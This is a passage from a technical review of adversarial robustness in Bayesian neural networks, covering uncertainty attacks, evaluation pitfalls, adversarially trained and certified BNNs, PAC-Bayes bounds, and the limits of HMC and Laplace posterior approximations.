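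For classification, the paper trains a BNN with VI on MNIST and tests whether its entropy can distinguish digits from letters. Letters had clearly higher entropy without an attack, but perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5 nearly removed the difference. If intensities run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to changing each of the 784 pixels by 0.018, far less than the 0.3 that Feng and colleagues allowed. Raising the entropy for digits was easier than lowering it for letters. The network had only two hidden layers of ten units each, so these perturbation sizes may not carry over to larger models.

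An attacker who submitted enough inputs designed to raise the model's uncertainty would overwhelm the people who review rejected inputs. Lowering the uncertainty threshold for rejection makes this attack easier, but raising it means the system accepts more wrong predictions.

### How far can an attacker move the uncertainty?

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (2025), propose a single measure that covers attacks in both directions. For each input they find the perturbation that raises the predictive entropy $H$ most, $\delta^{\uparrow}$, and the one that lowers it most, $\delta^{\downarrow}$. The *uncertainty span* is the difference:

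$$H\big(f(x+\delta^{\uparrow})\big) - H\big(f(x+\delta^{\downarrow})\big)$$

If the span is small, no attack within the budget can change the uncertainty much, whatever the attacker's goal. For example, an earlier attack by Galil and El-Yaniv leaves every predicted class unchanged but makes the model less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. Its success on each input depends on one end of the span.

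Ledda and colleagues ask whether adversarial training, which aims only to prevent wrong answers, also shrinks the span. Their theory covers two classes. Suppose that the true probability of class A at some input is $z$, and that an attacker can always shift the network's probability by $\beta$. Ordinary training would make the network output $z$. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the shift, and the best output becomes

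$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z - 1)$$

which is closer to one half. With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$ the network outputs 0.74, and its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. So adversarially trained networks should be underconfident, and most of the networks that Ledda and colleagues tested were.

The inference from there to a small span is weaker. Preventing wrong answers does limit how far an attacker can raise the entropy, because with two classes the entropy is highest at the decision boundary. But the argument about lowering it is only that when a network starts with higher entropy, the entropy has to fall further to reach a dangerous level. A higher starting point also leaves more room for the entropy to fall, so it does not by itself limit the span.

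The measurements give some support. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average span of 14 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a maximum possible entropy of 2.30. This range excludes a 15th network that was tested, because its gradients are unreliable. In image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, the average span was 2.64 for an ordinary model, close to the maximum of 3.04, and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one. The two models had different architectures, so the training may not account for all of the difference.

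Robust accuracy predicted the span imperfectly. A ResNet-18 with 52.48% robust accuracy had the smallest reliable span, and a larger network with 63.89% had the largest. The larger network was also the worst at recognising unfamiliar classes under attack. Its AUC fell from 0.840 to 0.348, which means it usually appeared more certain about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. The AUCs of the other five networks in this test fell to between 0.64 and 0.68.

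None of these networks has a posterior. Ledda and colleagues had to use the entropy of single networks because robust models that also measure epistemic uncertainty are hard to find. Their results therefore set a standard for BNNs, whose uncertainty should be harder to manipulate than the entropy of an adversarially trained network of the same size.

### Checks for an evaluation

Feng and colleagues give advice on testing BNNs, based on the errors they found. The list below follows their advice, with reasons from the cases above.

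1. Attack the loss of the averaged prediction. Averaging the sampled networks' gradients instead weakens only the attack on the BNN, which biases the comparison with an ordinary network.
2. Make sure that the softmax is applied only once. A ten-class loss that never leaves the range from 1.46 to 2.46 is a sign of the error.
3. Fix the normalisation layers at their stored values, but keep dropout and any other randomness switched on, as it would be in use.
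4. Watch the size of the gradients throughout the attack. If they are zero, rescale the raw outputs while computing the attack, and test the result on the original model.
5. Raise the budget until the model breaks. With intensities from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. If accuracy stays high, the attack is at fault. The flat accuracies of the BNN that Bender and his co-authors trained for diverse gradients would have prompted this check.
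6. If the model still seems robust, attack a single network built from the posterior, or a few fixed samples, and try the resulting images on the full BNN. An attack on the network without dropout is what finally broke the cats-and-dogs classifier.
7. If PGD fails, use AutoAttack, whose black-box part can find adversarial examples that gradients miss.
8. Attack everything the system relies on. If it rejects uncertain inputs, the attack should aim for confident mistakes, and a separate test should measure how many clean inputs an attacker can get rejected.

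## Can robustness be built into Bayesian training, and can it be proved?

Training a BNN only on clean images does not favour networks that withstand attacks. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images, does favour them and makes BNNs much harder to fool. But it has the same effect on a single network, so robustness can be credited to the posterior only if the BNN beats a single network trained on the same attacks. Most papers on the subject do not make that comparison.

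Other researchers try to prove that no attack within a budget can succeed. Many BNNs that survived a weak attack have failed against a better one, and a proof would also cover attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Training a posterior on attacked images

Variational inference looks for a distribution $q$ over weights that has a low average training loss and stays close to the prior $p$. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Adv-BNN* (2018), by Xuanqing Liu and co-authors, adds an attacker to the loss:

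$$\min_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[L(w,\, x_i+\eta_i,\, y_i)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Training alternates between PGD on the images and gradient descent on $q$. The maximum is outside the expectation, so the attacker must find one perturbation that works against the whole distribution of networks. The paper reports significantly better robustness than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (another ten-class photograph dataset) and a 143-class version of ImageNet.

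However, its attack followed the gradient of a single newly drawn network at each PGD step. *Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) repeated the STL-10 test with gradients averaged over many draws, and also tuned the training of the single network used for comparison. The table gives accuracy at two budgets.

| Training | No attack | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
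|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| *Adv-BNN* | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| *Adv-BNN*, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

A single network has only one gradient, so averaging doesn't change the attack on it. The averaged attack eliminates the BNN's seven-point lead at the smaller budget, and at the larger budget the BNN does worse than the single network. Training the BNN on averaged attacks puts it ahead again, by 0.6 and 2.6 points, but Zimmermann notes that training settings could explain a gap of that size.

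Even these figures may overstate the BNN's robustness, because averaging the gradients is usually still a weaker attack than differentiating the loss of the averaged prediction. The original *Adv-BNN*'s main advantage is its accuracy without an attack, which is six points higher than the single network's, with nearly the same robust accuracy at the smaller budget. That advantage disappeared when the BNN was trained on the stronger attack, so it probably came from weaker adversarial training rather than the posterior.

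### A likelihood that includes the worst case

The main objection to Bayesian robustness is that the likelihood rewards any predictive feature, including fragile ones. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, change the likelihood itself. In the version they use in their experiments, it is a weighted average of the network's probability for the correct class on the clean image and the lowest such probability anywhere in the epsilon-ball:

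$$p_{\text{rob}}(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, p(y \mid x, w) + (1-\lambda) \min_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} p(y \mid x+\eta, w)$$

They set $\lambda = 0.25$. Suppose that network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.1 in the worst case, while network B gives it 0.8 and 0.6. The ordinary likelihood is 1.125 times higher for A. The robust likelihood is 0.30 for A and 0.65 for B, or about 2.2 times higher for B. Over ten such images, this ratio exceeds 2,000. The robust likelihood therefore shifts the posterior away from networks that rely on fragile features, which neither averaging nor a Gaussian prior could do.

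Finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so they replace it with a lower bound from *interval bound propagation* (IBP). This starts from the range of values that each pixel can take and computes a range for each unit, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs before the activation function have

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then acts on both ends of each range. The final ranges always contain the true outputs, but they can be much too wide because IBP treats the units in a layer as if they could vary independently. For example, suppose that two hidden units both output $x$, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and that the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but IBP gives a range from −1 to 1.

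Training on this bound favours weights for which the bound is tight. PGD could also approximate the minimum, but it may miss the worst input.

Wicker, Chen and colleagues trained BNNs with five approximations to the posterior and measured their *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a BNN provably classifies correctly throughout the epsilon-ball. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, certified accuracy was zero both for BNNs with the ordinary likelihood and for BNNs trained on PGD attacks, although the latter kept about 80% accuracy under PGD. With the IBP likelihood, certified accuracy reached 75%. The best certified accuracy was 73% on Fashion-MNIST at the same budget and 50% on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, an eighth of the standard budget. Feng and colleagues found errors in code for attacking BNNs trained for guaranteed robustness, which is a reason to distrust the PGD accuracies but not the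 certified accuracies, which are computed without an attack.

The comparison shows what the likelihood contributes, but it can't isolate the posterior's contribution because it includes no single network trained on the same bound and tested in the same way. The authors describe their CIFAR-10 result as comparable to the best for ordinary networks at the time, which suggests little gain from the posterior. The 75% on MNIST also came from SWAG, which only fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through. If the robustness came from closeness to the true posterior, one would expect HMC to do best.

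### An attacker who behaves unpredictably

Worst-case training assumes that the attacker always finds the most damaging perturbation. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, instead describe the attacker by an *adversarial channel*, a probability distribution $p(x' \mid x, w)$ over the altered image $x'$ given the clean image $x$ and the model's weights $w$. The channel could be a one-step gradient attack with added random noise, a random choice among several attacks, or a second neural network trained to attack the model.

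The channel leads to two defences. The *proactive* one changes training. It replaces the probability of each correct label with its average over the attacker's possible actions:

$$r_w(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, w)}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]$$

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of these averages over the training set, and prediction works as in any other BNN.

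The *reactive* defence trains on clean images and, at test time, infers which clean images a given image $x'$ might have come from. Bayes' rule gives a distribution over these clean images, $p(x \mid x', w) \propto p(x' \mid x, w)\,p(x)$, and the BNN averages its predictions over them. The exact version also gives more weight to sampled networks under which $x'$ is more probable. Both steps need a probability distribution over natural images, and Arce and colleagues use the training images as a substitute. The network therefore classifies the training images instead of $x'$, which only determines how much each training image counts.

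Several existing defences are special cases of the proactive and reactive defences. The proactive defence becomes ordinary adversarial training if the attacker always picks the worst perturbation, the prior is flat and a MAP estimate replaces the posterior. Keeping the posterior, with the same worst-case attacker, gives the robust posterior from *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*. The reactive defence becomes *randomised smoothing* if the weights are fixed, the channel adds Gaussian noise and every clean image is equally likely in advance. Randomised smoothing averages a network's predictions over noisy copies of the input.

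In practice, the proactive method averages the logarithm of the label's probability, which is easier to optimise than the logarithm of the average. This also changes what the network learns, by giving more weight to the attacks on which it does badly. For example, suppose the attacker acts half the time. The formula above gives the same score to a network with probabilities of 0.9 on clean images and 0.1 on attacked ones as to a network with 0.5 on both, since both average 0.5. The averaged logarithms are −1.20 and −0.69, so the practical method scores the second network higher.

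#### Does the channel or the posterior help?

Arce and colleagues tested BNNs on MNIST with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2.0. If pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change all 784 pixels by 0.07 each.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| One-step attacks without noise, half clean images | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attacks with noise, half clean images | 96% | 67% |
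| Several one-step attacks with noise | 97% | 70% |
| Learned attacker, half clean images | 96% | 60% |
| Reactive, networks reweighted | 89% | 81% |
| Reactive, networks weighted equally | 87% | 77% |

The undefended model has a posterior and keeps only 6% accuracy, so the other gains come from the defences. None of the models is a single network, so it is unknown whether a single network would gain as much from the same training.

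The second row is the paper's version of standard adversarial training, which is weaker than the usual method because it trains on one-step attacks instead of running PGD at each training step. The network's accuracy is 44% against a one-step attack but 14% against a 50-step attack, so it mainly learned to resist the attack it trained on. Simply adding noise to the training attack raised accuracy against the 50-step attack to 67%, but the paper does not show that noise would help a network trained with PGD. The paper also reports an advantage over one-step training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

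The reactive defences have the highest accuracy under attack but lose seven to nine points on clean images. An attacker can influence their predictions only by changing the weight given to each training image. If those weights barely change when the input changes slightly, PGD gets little useful gradient, so a black-box attack would be a valuable check on the accuracy under attack.

*How to Beat a Bayesian Adversary* (2025) trains a network with a single set of weights against an attacker that draws perturbations at random, with damaging ones more probable. "Bayesian" here refers to the distribution over attacks. The method is a softer form of adversarial training and does not test whether a posterior over weights helps.

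*Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, by Ye and Zhu (2018), alternates between drawing weights that give a low loss on the attacked data and drawing attacked data that give a high loss. Arce and colleagues prove that no joint distribution is consistent with both steps, because the first requires the joint density to fall as the loss rises and the second requires the density to rise with the loss. The procedure therefore does not sample from a valid posterior, though it may still produce a useful defence.

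### What should a certificate guarantee?

A BNN could be robust in two senses, and Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define both. Let $T$ be the set of inputs that the attacker can reach and $S$ the set of safe outputs. *Probabilistic robustness* is the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe on the whole of $T$:

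$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, S) = \Pr_{w \sim p(w \mid D)}\big[\, f_w(x') \in S \ \text{ for all } x' \in T \,\big]$$

A BNN has *decision robustness* if the decision based on its posterior average is safe for every input in $T$.

In the two-weight model, suppose the input is (0.3, 0), the attacker can change $x_2$ by up to 0.5 in either direction, and a positive output is safe. A sampled model is safe on the whole region if $0.3\,w_1 > 0.5\,|w_2|$, which holds for about 45% of the posterior. The posterior mean output is 0.297 whatever the attacker does to $x_2$, so the decision is robust even though most of the sampled models are not.

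The posterior average can also misclassify an input even when most of the sampled networks are robust. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, 60% of the sampled networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 everywhere in $T$, while the other 40% give it a probability of zero at one particular input. Probabilistic robustness is 60%, but the average probability of the correct class at that input is only 0.31. Decision robustness is the property that matters for a system that acts on the posterior average.

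### Adding up boxes of weights

To certify an ordinary network, IBP only has to follow a range of inputs through fixed weights. A BNN's weights vary too. Wicker, Patane and colleagues bound probabilistic robustness from below as follows:

1. Draw a weight setting from the posterior and put a box around it, for example 2.5 posterior standard deviations either way in each weight.
2. Propagate the range of inputs and the box of weights through the network together. The smallest and largest values of each product of a weight and an activation lie at the ends of their ranges, so it is enough to check four combinations.
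3. If every output in the resulting range is safe, every network in the box is safe, so keep the box.
4. Repeat with more boxes that do not overlap, and add up the posterior probability of those kept.

For a posterior with independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight. Boxes in which every network fails give an upper bound in the same way. A bound on decision robustness is the sum, over all the boxes, of each box's probability times the lowest probability that any network in the box gives the correct class on any input in $T$. The part of the posterior outside the boxes counts as zero.

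#### Why boxes fail in large networks

Each weight has a 99.73% chance of lying within three standard deviations of its mean, but the weights lie in the box only if all of them meet this condition. With 1,000 independent weights, the probability is $0.9973^{1000}$, or 6.7%. The last column gives the width a single box would need to hold 95% of the posterior.

| Number of weights | Share of posterior within ±3 standard deviations | Half-width needed for 95% |
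|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 4.1 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | about 2 in a trillion | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in $10^{117}$ | 5.0 |

A slightly wider box would hold most of the posterior, but its bounds would be too loose to be useful. Suppose a unit has 784 incoming weights, each with a posterior standard deviation of $s$, and all its inputs equal 1. The sum of the weights has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{784}\,s = 28s$, because independent errors mostly cancel. A box that extends five standard deviations in every weight includes the case in which every weight is off by that much in the same direction, which shifts the sum by $784 \times 5s = 3{,}920s$, or 140 times its standard deviation. Small boxes give tighter bounds, but each contains almost none of the posterior, so covering it would take an enormous number of them.

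This problem does not arise with HMC, because HMC represents the posterior as a finite list of $N$ weight settings. Each setting becomes a box of zero width with probability $1/N$. The certificate is exact for that list but does not cover the rest of the posterior. The certified accuracies from 2021 are of this type. They average the IBP bounds of a fixed set of sampled networks, and the same calculation would work for any ensemble.

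#### Reported certificates

The largest demonstration is an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of 40 BNNs, each with 125 hidden units. Wicker, Patane and colleagues divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million regions. They report probabilistic robustness above 0.98 in 74.0% of the regions and below 0.05 in 20.6%. The system gave the right advice 92% of the time, so about 18% of its decisions were correct but not certifiably robust. The calculation took 61 hours.

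They also trained a convolutional BNN with 471,000 weights to distinguish two kinds of traffic sign. With robust training, they certified 53.8% of 250 test images as correctly classified at a budget of 2/255. They could not certify any images without robust training, but it reduced accuracy from 98% to between 72% and 74%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the published method. For the collision-avoidance system, the paper reports using five boxes, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either way. With four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs, each network has at least 1,255 weights, so five such boxes hold less than a millionth of an independent Gaussian posterior. By the paper's formula, the lower bound on probabilistic robustness could not exceed one in a million, let alone reach 0.98. The three boxes used for the traffic-sign network would hold even less. Either the boxes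 were wider than reported, or the certificates cover much less than the full posterior.

The method can also certify uncertainty, which would guard against attacks that make a BNN confident about unfamiliar inputs. Wicker, Patane and colleagues showed pictures of clothing to a BNN trained on MNIST digits. They report that no perturbation of up to 0.06 could raise its confidence above 40%, though they could guarantee nothing at 0.10. For the traffic-sign network, they certified that confidence would stay below 55% on 398 of 400 images of random noise and on eight of ten nonsense signs. However, that network has only two classes and is wrong a quarter of the time, so it may seldom be much more than 55% confident.

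#### A small chance of error

Much of the difficulty comes from demanding certainty about every network in the posterior. Wicker, Chen and colleagues point out that standard concentration inequalities can extend a certificate to a BNN that draws new weights for each prediction. Draw $N$ networks, compute for each a lower bound on the correct class's probability anywhere in the epsilon-ball, and average the bounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over the whole posterior is lower than this by at most

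$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

except with probability $\delta$. With 1,000 networks and $\delta$ = 1% the margin is 0.048, and it doesn't depend on the number of weights.

The chance of error in such guarantees comes only from the random draw of networks used in the calculation, which the attacker does not control. Reducing it from 1% to one in a billion takes only 4.5 times as many networks. Wicker, Patane and colleagues object that these guarantees may not be enough where safety is critical, but the method is limited by the quality of the bound for each network, since IBP becomes looser as networks get deeper.

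### Averaging before searching for the worst input

All these calculations find the worst input separately for each network or box, then average the results. This misses any cancellation between networks, which was the original argument for using a posterior. In the two-weight model, choosing the worst $x_2$ for each sampled model gives an output of $0.3\,w_1 - 0.5\,|w_2|$, which averages −0.10 over the posterior. Even infinitely many tiny boxes therefore could not certify that the average output stays positive. But the average output is 0.297 whatever $x_2$ the attacker chooses, because an input that lowers one sampled model's output raises another's.

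Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid boxes of weights by averaging first. Write $z$ for the activations entering a layer, $W_k$ for the random weights of layer $k$, and $h$ for the final softmax. Their method works backwards from the last layer $K$:

$$V_K(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(W_K z)\big], \qquad V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{k-1}z)\big)\big]$$

Each $V_k$ gives the BNN's output for activations $z$, averaged over the weights of all later layers. If the weights of different layers are independent, $V_0(x)$ is exactly the posterior average prediction for the input $x$. The remaining task is to find the lowest value of $V_0$ over the epsilon-ball.

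Each step is manageable because a sum of independent Gaussian weights times fixed activations is itself Gaussian. A unit's average ReLU output then depends only on the mean and standard deviation of its signal, by the same formula as for the single ReLU unit with a random off-data weight. This function is convex, so a tangent plane bounds it from below and a plane through points on its edge bounds it from above. The method therefore tracks the mean and standard deviation of each unit's signal instead of the range of every weight. A separate bound covers the few activations that fall outside the region where the planes apply, so the method accounts for the whole Gaussian approximation, including its tails.

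The main competing method, by Berrada and co-authors, truncates each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations. Adams and colleagues calculate that truncating at three standard deviations leaves only 0.1% of the posterior for a network with two hidden layers of 48 units. On a robot-arm regression task with three hidden layers of 64 units, *BNN-DP* confined the average prediction to a range 0.35 wide. The competing method's range was more than 12,000 wide with truncation at five standard deviations and more than 59,000 wide at three.

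For classification, they report the average *certified radius*, the largest perturbation budget at which they can prove that the predicted class stays the same.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 64 units | 0.0150 | 0.0128 |
| One hidden layer, 512 units | 0.0131 | 0.0092 |
| Two hidden layers, 64 units each | 0.0073 | 0.0048 |
| Two hidden layers, 256 units each | 0.0049 | 0.0032 |
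| Three hidden layers, 64 units each | 0.0032 | 0.0015 |

Going from one to three hidden layers reduced the certified radius on MNIST almost fivefold. The true robustness may not fall as much, because the errors of the linear bounds accumulate from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, the best average radius was 0.00011, for a BNN with three small convolutional layers. If intensities run from 0 to 1, that radius is about 285 times smaller than the standard budget and less than a thirtieth of the smallest step between colour values in an ordinary image file. For convolutional networks, the truncating method certified somewhat larger radii, but only for the truncated posterior, and took about a hundred times as long.

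These radii can't be fairly compared with the certified accuracy of 75% on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, because that BNN was trained on the bound later used to certify it, and its certificate covered only a fixed set of sampled networks. *BNN-DP* certifies the whole approximate posterior, which is harder. Both guarantees concern the approximate posterior, and the exact posterior may behave differently.

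### From certified images to new ones

A certificate covers one image at a time. *PAC-Bayes bounds* say how well robustness on the training set carries over to new images from the same source. Let $R_\epsilon(w)$ be the probability that an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can make network $w$ misclassify a new image, and let $\hat{R}_\epsilon(w)$ be the share of the $n$ training images for which this is possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, every distribution $q$ over weights satisfies

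$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[R_\epsilon(w)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\hat{R}_\epsilon(w)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is the standard bound for ordinary errors. It still holds under attack because whether an attacker can cause a mistake on an image has a yes-or-no answer, just like whether the network makes a mistake on it. The prior $p$ has to be fixed before seeing the training data.

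The divergence term measures how much the network has learned from the data. If the data narrow the distribution of 1,000 weights to a tenth of its prior width and leave the means unchanged, each weight adds 1.8 to the divergence. With 50,000 training images and $\delta$ = 5%, the bound then allows the robust error on new images to exceed the training value by up to 13 percentage points. With 10,000 such weights, the gap can reach 43 points, which makes the bound almost useless. Directions that the data do not constrain add nothing to the divergence, because their posterior equals their prior. A network with millions of weights can therefore still have a useful bound if the data constrain only a few directions.

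A PAC-Bayes bound still requires certificates. The first term on the right is the robust error on the training images, which PGD can only underestimate. A valid guarantee needs an upper limit on that error, which comes from a certificate for each image, so any looseness in IBP carries over to the final bound.

The bound also covers the average error of individual sampled networks, not the error of their combined prediction. An attack that fools a majority vote must fool at least half of the networks, so the vote's robust error is at most twice the average. In the two-weight model, 55% of the sampled models fail somewhere in the region, so the limit is an uninformative 110%, even though their average output is always safe. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* derives bounds of this kind for linear models. Arce and colleagues leave PAC-Bayes bounds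 for their more general attackers to future work.

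## Why is the exact posterior out of reach, and what do approximations lose?

The cancellation theorem and Gal and Smith's argument about detection both concern the exact posterior, but every attack on a deep BNN described so far targeted an approximation. Supporters of the Bayesian approach can therefore blame its failures on poor inference. The strength of that argument depends on what the approximations get wrong. Some remove nearly all the uncertainty in unconstrained directions, where it matters most for detection, while others keep it with little overhead.

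### An integral with one dimension per weight

Bayes' rule divides by $p(D)$, and computing that constant means integrating over every weight:

$$p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

A network with 700 weights is tiny by current standards, but trying every combination of ten values per weight would take $10^{700}$ evaluations. This makes exhaustive search impractical, but it doesn't prove that no shortcut exists.

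Sampling methods avoid computing the constant $p(D)$. HMC decides whether to move from one weight setting to another using only the ratio of their posterior densities, in which $p(D)$ cancels. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape of height $U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$. Each draw starts by giving every weight a random velocity from a standard normal distribution. HMC then simulates the ball's motion in small steps and either accepts the final position or returns to the start, with a probability that corrects for the simulation's errors. Each step needs the gradient of $U$, and because $U$ includes the loss on every training example, computing that gradient takes a pass through the whole training set.

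The unconstrained directions determine how long the ball has to roll. Along such a direction only the prior contributes to the height, which is $w^2/2\sigma^2$, and the weight swings back and forth like a mass on a spring. If it starts at $w_0$ with velocity $v$, its position after time $t$ is

$$w(t) = w_0\cos(t/\sigma) + \sigma v \sin(t/\sigma)$$

After a quarter of a swing, at $t = \pi\sigma/2$, the first term is zero and the weight equals $\sigma v$, which is a draw from the prior independent of the starting point. But the steps have to be short enough for the directions the data constrain most sharply, or the simulated motion becomes unstable. HMC therefore needs a lot of computation when some directions are much narrower than others. The same difference in width lets a detector tell attacked inputs from clean ones.

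In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of a CIFAR-10 classifier using HMC runs of a quarter swing. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, each draw took 70,248 steps. The two groups that disagree about HMC under attack both used 20 steps. The network was a ResNet-20 with about 270,000 weights, roughly a fortieth as many as a ResNet-18. Three chains took over 60 million passes through the training data on 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's machine-learning accelerators, compared with a few hundred passes for ordinary training.

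A few draws are enough for good accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the later work on corrupted images, Izmailov and colleagues found that an HMC-sampled MNIST network scored 98.2% with 10 draws and 98.3% with 1,200. More draws helped on inputs unlike the training data, with accuracy under the stripe corruption rising from 28.2% with 10 draws to 34.8% with 100 and 38.0% with 1,200.

### Did the chains cover the posterior?

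Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues checked their chains with a statistic called $\hat{R}$, which compares a quantity's variance over all the pooled chains to its average variance within a single chain. A value near 1 suggests that the chains cover the same range. If a weight stays near 1 in one chain and near −1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, its pooled variance is about 100 times its variance within a chain.

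For predicted probabilities on test inputs, $\hat{R}$ was below 1.1 in 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews. $\hat{R}$ was also small for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. Plots of the posterior density on planes through sampled networks supported this, since they looked different when the networks came from separate chains.

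Lucius Bushnaq argues in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that this failure undermines the results. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and simple functions occupy far more of weight space than complicated ones. A chain could show good agreement on predictions while spending too much time in small regions and too little in large ones. Bushnaq suspects that this is why the sampled BNNs generalised worse than ordinary networks.

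The objection to the diagnostic is sound, but the explanation is doubtful. The BNNs were more accurate than ordinary networks on normal test images and less accurate only on shifted ones. First-layer weights that keep their prior distribution account for much of that pattern, and would do so even with perfect sampling.

Some of the poor mixing is also harmless, because reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves the function unchanged. A network with three hidden layers of 16 units has $(16!)^3$, or about $10^{40}$, equivalent orderings of each weight setting, and visiting only one of them doesn't affect the sampler's predictions.

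The good $\hat{R}$ result is the more worrying one for robustness because it was computed on test inputs. Suppose that one chain in the original two-weight model is stuck at $w_2 = 0.8$ and another at $w_2 = -0.8$. Every test input has $x_2 = 0$, so the chains' predictions agree and $\hat{R}$ is near 1. At the attacked input (0.3, −0.5), however, they predict −0.1 and 0.7 respectively. Computing $\hat{R}$ on attacked or noisy inputs would reveal this disagreement. The HMC samples in the work on corrupted images are somewhat reassuring about first-layer weights, because their spread along low-variance directions almost exactly matched the prior's.

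#### Modes that compute different functions

The posterior of a neural network has many separate peaks, or *modes*, and not all of them are reorderings of each other. To move between modes, a chain may have to cross a region where the total training loss is much higher. If the loss is 100 higher, the posterior density there is lower by a factor of $e^{100}$, so a chain will seldom cross it.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, recommend running many chains in parallel, each from a separately trained network. This finds more modes but not their relative probabilities. If ten chains never leave the modes where they started, each contributes a tenth of the average prediction, even if one mode has most of the posterior probability and another has almost none. Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large BNN on a realistic budget. They also think the usual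 diagnostics are inadequate, because reorderings and other symmetries make checks on weights uninformative, while checks on predictions can give good scores to chains that are misleadingly alike.

### Gaussians that are too large to store

Fitting a Gaussian around one mode avoids long chains, but its covariance matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. A million weights give $10^{12}$ entries, or 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights would need about 500 terabytes.

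*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid storing the matrix. The curvature of the training loss is built from the derivatives of the network's outputs on the training data, so software can multiply a vector by the curvature matrix without constructing the matrix itself. This saves memory but requires more computation. The older remedy keeps only the diagonal, which treats all weights as independent.

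#### Zero curvature

Even a Gaussian with a full covariance can have the wrong shape. In directions where the loss has zero curvature, the width of the Laplace approximation comes from the prior alone, as the covariance formula in *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) implies. This width is correct for the weight $w_2$ in the two-weight model, but it is badly wrong when the loss is flat at the minimum and rises further away.

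Suppose the total training loss along some direction is $10{,}000\,w^4$ and the prior is standard normal. The loss has zero second derivative at $w = 0$, so the Laplace approximation keeps the prior's standard deviation of 1, while the true posterior has a standard deviation of 0.058. At $w = 1$, a typical draw from the approximation, the training loss is 10,000.

Samples from a Laplace approximation often fit the training data poorly. Roy and colleagues saw this only in networks with more weights than the data could determine. When they added training data without changing the network's size, fewer directions had zero curvature and the fit improved.

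The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed *singular learning theory* for flat regions like these. A model is *singular* if the matrix that measures how its predictions respond to its weights has zero eigenvalues at some weight settings. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) explains that the best-fitting weights of such models generally form a continuous set instead of isolated points.

The theory's main quantity is the *learning coefficient* $\lambda$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of weight space with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^\lambda$. If the loss grows quadratically in all $d$ weight directions, $\lambda = d/2$, which is the value *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives for regular models. A direction in which the loss grows as $w^4$ contributes only 1/4, and an unconstrained direction contributes nothing.

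The coefficient matters because the posterior average depends on the probability of whole regions, which differ in volume. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the formula for a region $\mathcal{U}$ around a minimum with average training loss $\ell_n$, after $n$ examples:

$$-\log Z_n(\mathcal{U}) \approx n\,\ell_n + \lambda \log n$$

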